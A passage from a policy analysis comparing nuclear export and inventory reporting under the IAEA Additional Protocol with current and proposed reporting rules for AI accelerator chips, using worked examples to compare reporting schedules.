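The rule may now apply to very little trade. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The company still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

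### The AI Diffusion Rule

A year earlier, in January 2025, the Biden administration had issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as a tiered, worldwide licensing framework for advanced chips. The tiers set limits on total computing power for many countries and companies. Enforcing those limits would have required a running total of shipments to each.

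Exporters did not have to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule's changes until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which confirms that BIS never enforced it. The rule's reporting conditions therefore produced no usable record of accelerators.

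The November rule also ended a special approval for data centers (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Under the validated end-user program, BIS vets a foreign recipient once, and suppliers can then send it approved goods without a new license each time. BIS extended the program to data centers in 2024. Operators that applied had to describe their site, security and customers, and then accept reporting duties and visits from US officials. The general validated end-user program continues, but the United States no longer has a program designed to have foreign data centers report to it directly.

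### The new monthly reports

The November rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

In the five countries, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips without a license, provided that the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. National Law Review lists the required information:

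- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product name, stock number and export-control classification
- the chip's processing performance
- the quantity and the date of the transaction

This is the closest existing equivalent to the protocol's quarterly export report, but reports are due sooner, on the first business day of the following month. If a supplier ships 2,000 accelerators to an American cloud company's Malaysian data center on 1 March 2027, its report is due on 1 April. A state that exported a reactor pump on the same day would have until 30 May. For a shipment on 31 March, the chip supplier has one day to report, compared with 60 under the protocol. A company can meet such a deadline more easily than a government because it reports its own sales.

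The monthly reports go only to BIS. Because they are a condition of an exemption, they cover American companies in the five countries but not, for example, a German company's purchase for a data center in Germany. National Law Review's list doesn't include serial numbers, and the supplier doesn't have to confirm later that the chips are still in place.

### Reports on who uses a data center

The same rule requires a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the center provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS sets the limit at 12 million total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS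 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among several sites that function as one. They also need permission if they start serving such customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already served such customers before the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to obtain a license.

A supplier has to obtain information about the data center's customers and their owners to show that it did not know of a prohibited use. Holland & Knight notes that if the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew. Much of what the US government learns about these sites will therefore stay in company files until BIS asks for it. A data center with no Chinese customers may have 100,000 accelerators and never declare them to anyone.

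Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, is exempt from the license requirement, but a company that relies on this exemption must file details with BIS.

### The Chip Security Act

None of these rules shows whether a chip stayed where the supplier sent it. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address that gap. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original text would require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. Exporters would file these reports after an incident rather than on a fixed schedule.

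The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 by a vote of 42 to 0 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism can be separate from the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a passage that allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Other options include statements from the company and location signals. To check location, a chip exchanges messages with servers at known places, and the response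 time is used to calculate the chip's maximum distance from them.

The kind of information the law produces would depend on the Commerce Department's choice. Audits could count the accelerators at a site on a particular day. Location signals could show that a chip had moved between counts, but only for chips that respond. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an operator could prepare for periodic inspections by moving chips in advance, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. This is a reasonable objection to audits, though the quoted text does not rule out unannounced visits.

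Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia staff telling him in technical discussions that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has since announced that it will require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for US government audits. The announcement is better evidence that some form of tracking is practical than Foster's recollection is, but it doesn't show how well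 the software would work against an owner who wanted to defeat it.

In July 2026 Senator Banks' office reproduced a report that the act and two other chip bills might become part of the annual defense bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to include all three, according to Eastland's unnamed sources, but neither chamber had passed the final package. Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority over rented computing power (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

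Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would reward people who report smuggling. Their tips could reveal shipments that no exporter would declare. The bill passed the Senate in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026), and its sponsors then sought passage in the House.

### Energy reports in the European Union

The EU has the most regular reporting system for data centers. The reporting requirement comes from its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, and Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 sets out the details. Data centers must report if their installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, enough for a few hundred modern accelerators. Sites used only for defense or civil protection are exempt.

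Operators sent their first reports by 15 September 2024. Since 2025, reports have been due by 15 May each year and have covered the previous calendar year. The protocol's annual update has the same deadline and covers the same period, but there is no sign that the EU took the date from the IAEA.

The report identifies the data center, its owner and its operator, and gives its location, floor area and installed computing power. It also covers electricity and water use, renewable energy, and the waste heat that others reuse. Operators report server and data storage capacity only as totals for the whole site. The regulation does not require them to report how many accelerators the site has, which models they are, who supplied them, or which chips arrived or left during the year.

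The reports go into a European database. The EU publishes totals for each country and for the Union but keeps figures for individual sites confidential. An agreement on accelerators could use the same list of sites and the same deadline, but it would have to add a chip count and any right to check it, because the current system exists to compare energy efficiency.

Electricity figures cannot replace a count of accelerators. A data center that uses an average of 50 megawatts would have about 35,700 accelerators if each one, together with its share of the servers, network and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, but only 25,000 if each uses 2 kilowatts. The estimate is less accurate if some chips are idle or part of the building houses ordinary servers.

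### Malaysia's planned disclosures

In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that a law would require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processors they import. He also wants to know where each site is and which companies are behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Of the 117 projects Malaysia had approved, 55 were operating.

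The Malaysian government wants to stop companies from re-exporting imported chips. Johari described companies that rented space in Malaysian data centers, brought in processors and later re-exported them. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) covered the plan soon after Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, came under suspicion of channeling Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Its parent, Megaspeed, has responded that it takes its export-control obligations extremely seriously. To detect re-exports, Malaysia would need an export record or a later count at the site as well as an import figure, which would not change when the chips left.

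Malaysia already has rules on the export, transit and transshipment of powerful US-origin chips. Reuters dates these rules to 2025, while the Malaysian digital minister dates them to July 2026. The new disclosures will apply only to processors under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), which is narrower than the first announcement suggested. The Digital Ministry expects to present its data-center bill in 2027. Johari has not said whether operators must give models and serial numbers or whether officials will inspect the sites.

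Data center operators that rent out space and power often know little about who uses the computers inside, and confidentiality agreements cover much of what they do know. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times wants the government to set up a secure reporting system first, so that it can identify the relevant sites without exposing commercial secrets.

### Estimates by outside researchers

Because there are no official counts, most of what the public knows about accelerator stocks comes from estimates. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, has tried several ways of estimating them.

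One method is to list the sites from public information, as Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) did for about 500 large AI computing systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They estimated that their list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Coverage is uneven because companies differ in how much they publish, and Chinese owners have become more secretive.

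Epoch AI also examines large data centers in satellite images and checks them against building permits and company announcements. It uses the visible cooling equipment to estimate how much heat a building can remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside can use. Epoch AI warns that the actual cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, depending on fan speed. Converting power into a number of chips adds further uncertainty. The method works best for very large sites, since a few hundred accelerators in an ordinary office building would not stand out in a satellite image.

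Epoch AI instead estimates chip sales from the sellers' revenue, using estimates of prices and of each model's share of sales. For example, a company that earned $30 billion from a hypothetical model priced between $30,000 and $40,000 would have sold between 750,000 and 1 million units. These totals show roughly how many accelerators exist, but not where they are or how many have since failed or changed hands.

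An inspectorate could use these estimates to look for large omissions. If a country declared 100,000 accelerators and satellite images suggested it had enough power for 400,000, the difference would exceed a factor of two and justify a question. A few thousand missing chips would be well within the estimates' error.

### Proposals for international declarations

Several proposals would replace estimates with a register of individual chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a system for verifying limits on large training runs. It includes a directory of who owns each specialized AI chip from the time it leaves the factory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, so the directory has to be complete enough to sample from. In *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) also recommend a chip register and random inspections, but for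 US export enforcement rather than a treaty.

A register of this kind is updated whenever a chip changes owner, and it does not need a separate report on exports. The current inventory can be calculated from the register if owners correctly enter every sale, loss and retirement, but a skipped entry leaves an error until an inspection finds it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers. Some, such as satellite imagery, energy monitoring and customs data analysis, need little cooperation from the suspected country. Others depend on inspectors gaining access to data centers and chip factories, or on chips that report their location or use. The paper describes historical precedents for each method and ways to evade it, but does not propose a reporting schedule.

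Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as those of past nuclear agreements. Baker recommends, among other things, building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers that let governments close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. The IAEA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme was also incomplete, but it included no such powers.

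*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, based on security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. These layers mostly concern what known chips are doing, and they need some way to establish where the chips are. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

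*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty with the most specific reporting duties. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI systems much more capable than people. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and have an international body track chips so that nobody can assemble a hidden cluster.

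States would place every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. They would give the international body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. They would also announce any transfer, including one within a country, at least 14 days in advance so that the body could observe it. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory.

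Like the Additional Protocol, the MIRI draft has separate rules for transfers and holdings. It requires notice before a transfer, even within a country, instead of a report afterward, and a quarterly register of holdings instead of an annual update. Its threshold is about 16 chips, far below those in current law, such as the 750 chips in the BIS rule. The draft is stricter because a ban on large training runs could fail if a single cluster went undetected, whereas BIS is trying to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent.

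## What would the split imply for AI accelerators?

An agreement on AI chips could adopt the protocol's quarterly export reports with few changes, but the protocol's annual declarations would need more. A nuclear site declaration describes each building but does not count the equipment inside. To compare the chips a country received with the chips it holds, an inspectorate would need a count of the chips at every data center on a known date and the right to verify that count regularly.

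### From nuclear reports to chip reports

| Nuclear report | Possible chip report | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Exports of Annex II goods | Shipment report with the model, quantity, serial numbers, destination and date | Include domestic deliveries |
| Import confirmation | Confirmation that a shipment arrived | Require it for every large shipment |
| Description of every building on a site | Inventory declaration for each data center | Count the accelerators |
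| Scale of operations at Annex I factories | Output of chip plants | Give exact numbers |
| Ten-year plans for the fuel cycle | Planned data centers | Use a shorter period |

Factory declarations would have to be much more precise than those under the protocol, which requires only a rough scale of production. If a plant declared about 2 million accelerators a year but made 5 percent more, 100,000 chips could leave the factory without appearing in any report.

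Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a requirement that combines several of these reports. States would tell an international organization the location, specifications and unique identifier of each advanced AI chip, and report the machines that make such chips. They could keep data-center chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and elimination facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. These categories would keep every chip accounted for until it is destroyed.

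The IAEA model text's ban on systematic verification could not apply to chip inventories, because without checks a holder could declare any number it wanted. Inspectors would have to check inventories routinely, as they already do for uranium and plutonium.

### Adding up the reports

An inspectorate could compare the two kinds of report with a simple balance:

*opening inventory + receipts − transfers − retirements = closing inventory*

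Receipts are chips that arrive from abroad or from domestic factories. Transfers are chips that leave the country, and retirements are chips that the owner has destroyed or put permanently out of use. The closing inventory is all remaining chips, including those in storage. The same equation works for a single data center if receipts and transfers also include moves between it and other sites in the country.

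Suppose Smalitania has no accelerators at the start of 2027. On 10 February, Ruritania sends it 20,000 by air, and they arrive the same day. Under the nuclear deadlines, Ruritania's export report is due on 30 May 2027, and Smalitania's inventory as of 31 December 2027 is due on 15 May 2028.

| Smalitania in 2027 | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 0 |
| Receipts | 20,000 |
| Transfers | 0 |
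| Retirements | 500 |
| Expected closing inventory | 19,500 |
| Declared closing inventory (17,500 installed, 300 in storage) | 17,800 |
| Unexplained | 1,700 |

If both countries report on the last permitted day, the inspectorate learns of the gap 460 days after the shipment. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as a data center that forgot to report, or chips on a truck between two cities on 31 December. But if someone diverted the chips in February 2027, the chips may by then have been running elsewhere for more than a year.

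Quarterly inventories would shorten the wait. Smalitania's inventory for 31 March 2027 would be due on 30 May, the same day as Ruritania's report, so the gap could appear after 109 days. The inventory would have to include chips that are not yet running, because Epoch AI notes that chips can take weeks or months after delivery to become operational. Suppose that on 31 March Smalitania has 6,000 accelerators installed, 11,800 awaiting installation and 500 on the way from the airport. These total 18,300, leaving 1,700 unexplained. If the inventory covered only installed chips, the gap would be 14,000, and the inspectorate would learn very little from it.

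Satellite images would probably not reveal 1,700 missing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a data center with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s uses about 10 megawatts. At that rate, 1,700 H100s would use about 1.7 megawatts, and their cooling equipment might look like that of a hospital or hotel. The paper also cites an image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

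Retirements are the easiest figure to abuse, because a diverted chip that the owner lists as scrap leaves no gap in the accounts. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of Nvidia's data-center chips at three to six years. A country with a steady stock of 20,000 chips of mixed ages would therefore retire roughly 3,300 to 6,700 a year, enough to hide 1,700 diverted ones. To verify retirements, inspectors would need serial numbers and would have to watch the chips being destroyed or see the remains.

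Chips in storage are easier to check because chips can't run without power, cooling and network connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of chips stacked on a table instead of in server racks.

### What import confirmation adds

The 1,700 chips could have disappeared before or after they reached Smalitania. If the inspectorate asked for confirmation on 30 May 2027, Smalitania would have to answer by 29 July, 169 days after the shipment. The answer would still come more than nine months before its annual inventory is due.

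If Smalitania confirms that 20,000 chips arrived, the missing chips were lost inside the country or left it without a report. If it confirms only 18,300, Ruritania's report is wrong, the chips disappeared on the way, or Smalitania is hiding some of them. The inspectorate can then ask the freight company for its records. Without confirmation, it would have to investigate all these possibilities at once, a year later.

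The importing state has to confirm only that an item arrived as the exporter reported. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Austria argued in 1996 that the IAEA would also need to know what happened to the item afterward, but the final text doesn't require this. The exporting state doesn't have to tell the importing state about its report, although the negotiating record shows that doing so would make confirmation easier.

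A chip agreement could require the exporter to send the same list of serial numbers to the inspectorate and the importing government. The importing government could then confirm each large shipment without waiting for a request. In 1992 the European Community proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear equipment, in which the IAEA and the recipient state would both receive copies of the export information.

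### Chips already in the country

Smalitania is an easy case because it starts with no accelerators. Many countries would start with a large stock, and the balance cannot reveal chips missing from the first inventory. If a country has 100,000 accelerators but declares only 80,000, its later reports can all be consistent while it keeps using the other 20,000.

Public information cannot reliably reveal such an omission. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Locating the chips is harder than identifying their owners. The data centers Epoch identified held only 15 percent of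 the total, though it looked only for large ones.

Governments could do better with chipmakers' own records. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census of existing chips and predicts very high coverage, because a few multinational companies hold most of them in large data centers. It says complete coverage would be much harder, partly because governments may be able to make companies falsify their records.

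MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would give states 120 days to find, count and consolidate their chips in declared facilities. The Additional Protocol allows 180 days for an initial declaration that involves no such count. A shorter deadline leaves less time to hide chips but makes honest mistakes more likely.

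Hidden chips should matter less as they age, as long as nobody adds new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracks all new chips, inspectors need to look for hidden ones only at the start of the agreement. Chips last three to six years, so much of an undeclared stock from 2027 might be out of service by 2033. Until then, the inspectorate would need whistleblowers, intelligence or old sales records to find it.

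### Why two reports could work better than one

Unlike a single register of owners, separate reports give the inspectorate two records from different parties. A chipmaker knows what it shipped, and a data center operator knows what is in its building, but either may lack the other's information. Epoch AI has tried to work out who owns the world's AI chips mainly from sales data. Because Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, Epoch relies on analysts' estimates and customers' investment spending to assign many of the chips to their final owners. Inventory declarations would provide this information directly.

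A few companies would have to declare most of the chips. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Declaring the remaining third would take more work because it is spread across dozens of smaller cloud companies, as well as research institutes and businesses that buy their own chips.

The supplier's report also makes a false inventory riskier. To hide 1,700 chips, Smalitania would have to persuade Ruritania's exporter to leave them out of its report too, or invent a convincing explanation for the mismatch. This check is strongest when the supplier and the holder answer to different governments. It would be much weaker for a Chinese data center with chips from Huawei, because one government has authority over both.

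Different rates of change are another reason for separate reports, though not necessarily for annual inventories. An accelerator may stay in the same building for years, but new ones keep arriving. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped nearly three times as much AI computing power in 2025 as in 2024. If a country's stock doubled every year, it would be about 29 percent larger than the declared figure by the time the inventory for 31 December was due on 15 May. By the day before the next inventory was due, it would be more than two and a half times that figure.

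### Why honest reports may not match

Two truthful reports can disagree because they record the same chips on different dates. If 1,200 accelerators leave Ruritania on 30 December and arrive on 3 January, they belong in one year's exports and the next year's inventory. The sale may also come long before the chips reach the company that will use them. Nvidia and other vendors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes may be a server assembler.

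Using different units can cause similar confusion. Researchers often convert different models into H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power. By Epoch's calculation, one of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100s, so 10,000 TPUv7s could appear as 10,000 chips in a shipment report and about 23,000 H100-equivalents in an inventory. Both reports should give the model and the number of individual accelerators, and the inspectorate can calculate the computing power.

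Several companies may also declare the same chip. An AI developer may rent it from a cloud company that co-owns it with outside investors and leases space from a data center operator. The simplest solution is to make the data center operator responsible for declaring the chips in its building, even if someone else owns them. Serial numbers would reveal any chips that were still declared twice.

The inspectorate would probably find many small mismatches, as the IAEA does when it matches shipments of uranium and plutonium, and would need a similar limit below which it doesn't ask questions. Baker assumes that the aim is to detect many undeclared chips, so a few missing ones would not matter. A percentage would be a poor limit because one percent of Smalitania's shipment is 200 chips, while one percent of a stock of 1 million is 10,000, enough for a large data center.

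### Secrecy and the precedent of 1992

Inventories would reveal more than most companies publish. Epoch AI writes that companies rarely disclose their Nvidia purchases. Meta was an exception in January 2024, when it said it planned to buy 340,000 Nvidia Hopper chips that year, but it never confirmed whether it did. A quarterly count at each site would show how fast a company was expanding and where, so competitors would have a strong interest in any leak.

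Governments would have similar worries about military computing. The protocol protects secrets mainly through managed access, which lets a state restrict what inspectors see during a visit. Germany wanted to allow such restrictions for "classified" information, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then call anything classified. The final text allows restrictions for safety, physical protection, commercial secrets and information that could help others build weapons. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that managed access does not reduce a state's duty to declare the location.

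That arrangement would protect chip inventories poorly, because the number of accelerators may itself be secret. The inspectorate could keep site figures confidential and publish only national totals, but a government that distrusted the inspectorate would still be telling it where its computing power is and how much each site has.

Leaving military sites out of the inventory could also reveal roughly how many accelerators they hold. Suppose foreign suppliers report sending a country 1 million accelerators, and it declares 900,000 at civilian sites. If nothing else explains the difference, roughly 100,000 are at military sites. To hide that number, the country would have to exclude the military chips from the shipment reports too, which would also hide diverted chips.

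The US protocol has a national security exclusion, but the government's analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* still calls US acceptance critical to achieving a strong model text, because many other states had urged the United States to take part. Large holders of AI chips could have similar influence over an agreement on accelerators, and might ask for a similar exclusion.

States have rejected equipment inventories before. In January 1992, IAEA staff proposed that states with comprehensive safeguards agreements report their stocks and domestic production of sensitive nuclear equipment by location, along with their exports and imports. Rosenthal and colleagues recount that Russia supported the proposal, while Japan opposed it, Canada opposed reports on production, and the United States opposed reports on both production and inventories. By May the staff had dropped production and inventories,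 and the remaining trade-only proposal became the Voluntary Reporting Scheme.

The 1992 debate suggests that governments would find inventories harder to accept than shipment reports. Many developing countries accepted even the trade reports only after the Board confirmed that they were voluntary and did not provide for verification. But this is only one case, and it involved many kinds of equipment in laboratories, workshops and power stations. Accelerators are more uniform and held by fewer organizations, so counting them should be easier.

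Arms control provides better precedents for inventories. The MIRI draft cites the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, whose parties gave inventories of their capital ships, and the 1991 START I treaty, which included a classified exchange of coordinates and site diagrams for strategic arms. But the parties to those treaties had agreed to limit their weapons and wanted to check each other's numbers. An agreement that only required states to report their chips would give them less in return for the same disclosure.

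### Where chips differ from nuclear equipment

Export reports would miss most of Huawei's AI chips because they leave out domestic sales. Epoch AI assigns all of these chips to Chinese customers because it found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. Some chips also never go through an ordinary sale to an outside buyer. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of chips it designs for itself. A chip agreement could avoid both gaps by starting the record when a finished accelerator leaves the factory.

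Production is concentrated enough to make this practical. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to memory. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI treats wafers, memory and packaging as separate stages when it estimates chip production, and has to assume how many good chips each wafer yields. The finished package is therefore the best unit to count.

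The package may then pass through several countries. Suppose a plant in Taiwan sends 10,000 accelerators to Ruritania, where another company builds them into servers and exports them to Smalitania. The two export reports add up to 20,000 accelerators, although only 10,000 exist. If each exporter names the next country, the balance is still correct, because Ruritania received 10,000 and sent 10,000 on. But if both name the data center in Smalitania as the final destination, Smalitania appears to have received 20,000. Shipment reports would need to list the next recipient and the intended data center separately.

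If a data center sells 800 used accelerators to a company in another city, the balances of both sites change but the national balance does not. If the buyer is abroad, the data center becomes an exporter, and it may never have filed an export report before. Advance notices like those in the MIRI draft would cover both kinds of sale. A less demanding agreement could require each site's inventory to list the chips that had arrived or left since the last count and name the other party.

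A more basic difference is that accelerators can be used remotely. A reactor produces plutonium where it stands, but a company can train an AI model on accelerators in another country. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives separate estimates of who uses this computing power.

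Even a perfect balance of chips would not show who was using them. Operators could also keep a register of the main jobs their chips run, including the model and the size of each job. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an operator could probably falsify a register this sparse. A more thorough register would record enough to repeat a training run, including the data and settings, but companies would be much more reluctant to share that information.

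Lists of chips would also go out of date faster than Annex II. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell generation largely displaced the H100 and H200 in 2025. The nuclear industry changes more slowly, yet Sevini and colleagues found that Annex II in 2023 still lacked heat exchangers and neutron detectors, which suppliers had added to the Trigger List in 1997.

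A chip agreement could define accelerators by performance instead of naming models, so that it would cover new models automatically. In 1997 the United States also favored technical limits for nuclear equipment, arguing that a test based on what goods were "designed for" would depend on the exporter's motives or beliefs. A fixed performance limit would still need regular review. As chips improve, the limit may begin to cover ordinary consumer products. And if developers learn to build dangerous AI systems with less computing power, weaker chips may become important.

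### Three possible schedules

The first schedule copies the nuclear intervals, with shipment reports every quarter and inventories once a year. The second requires both every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end. The third requires 14 days' notice before each shipment, as in the MIRI draft, and quarterly inventories.

The table compares the paperwork for a hypothetical country that has 40 data centers and exports 25 shipments of accelerators a month. In this example, each shipment arrives the day it leaves, and everyone reports on the last permitted day.

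| | Nuclear intervals | Both quarterly | Advance notices and quarterly inventories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment report or notice | 60 to 151 days after shipment | 60 to 151 days after shipment | 14 days before shipment |
| First inventory due after shipment | 135 to 500 days | 60 to 151 days | 60 to 151 days |
| Gap in Smalitania appears | After 460 days | After 109 days | After 109 days, or sooner if Smalitania confirms receipt |
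| National submissions a year | 5 | 8 | 304 |
| Data center counts a year | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| Main weakness | Chips can be missing for over a year | Chips can move between counts | Exporters may not announce every shipment |

Copying the nuclear intervals would be the easiest option to negotiate and the cheapest to run. It might be enough for an agreement meant to improve export controls or give governments a rough idea of who has large amounts of computing power. But it would be a poor way to enforce a limit on training, since a diverted cluster could do a lot of work before the next inventory.

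Quarterly reports on both sides would cut the delay in the example by 351 days. The country would send only three more national submissions, but its data centers would have to make four counts a year instead of one. Large operators should be able to produce most of these counts from records they already keep. The extra work would fall more heavily on small companies and on inspectors, who could check only a sample of the sites each quarter.

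Under either annual or quarterly inventories, an operator could borrow chips from another site just before a count. Counting every site on the same date would make this harder, and checking serial numbers would reveal a chip that appeared in two places. Neither measure would stop an operator from moving chips to an undeclared building after the count and returning them before the next one. Unannounced inspections could catch some of these moves.

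Advance notices would let inspectors record the chips' serial numbers and seal the crates before shipment. The MIRI draft also requires the sending and receiving states to coordinate with the international body on the route, custody and receipt, so a missing delivery could be noticed within days. For the shipment of 10 February 2027, notice would be due by 27 January. The burden would be heavy for a country with frequent exports, and heavier still if notices covered domestic moves. Most of the benefit would be lost if the inspectorate had no staff to send to the shipments.

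Shortening the filing deadline might be an easier improvement, since many chipmakers and data centers could report electronically. If quarterly reports were due 15 days after the quarter ends instead of 60, the gap in Smalitania could appear on 15 April 2027, after 64 days, without additional counts or reports.
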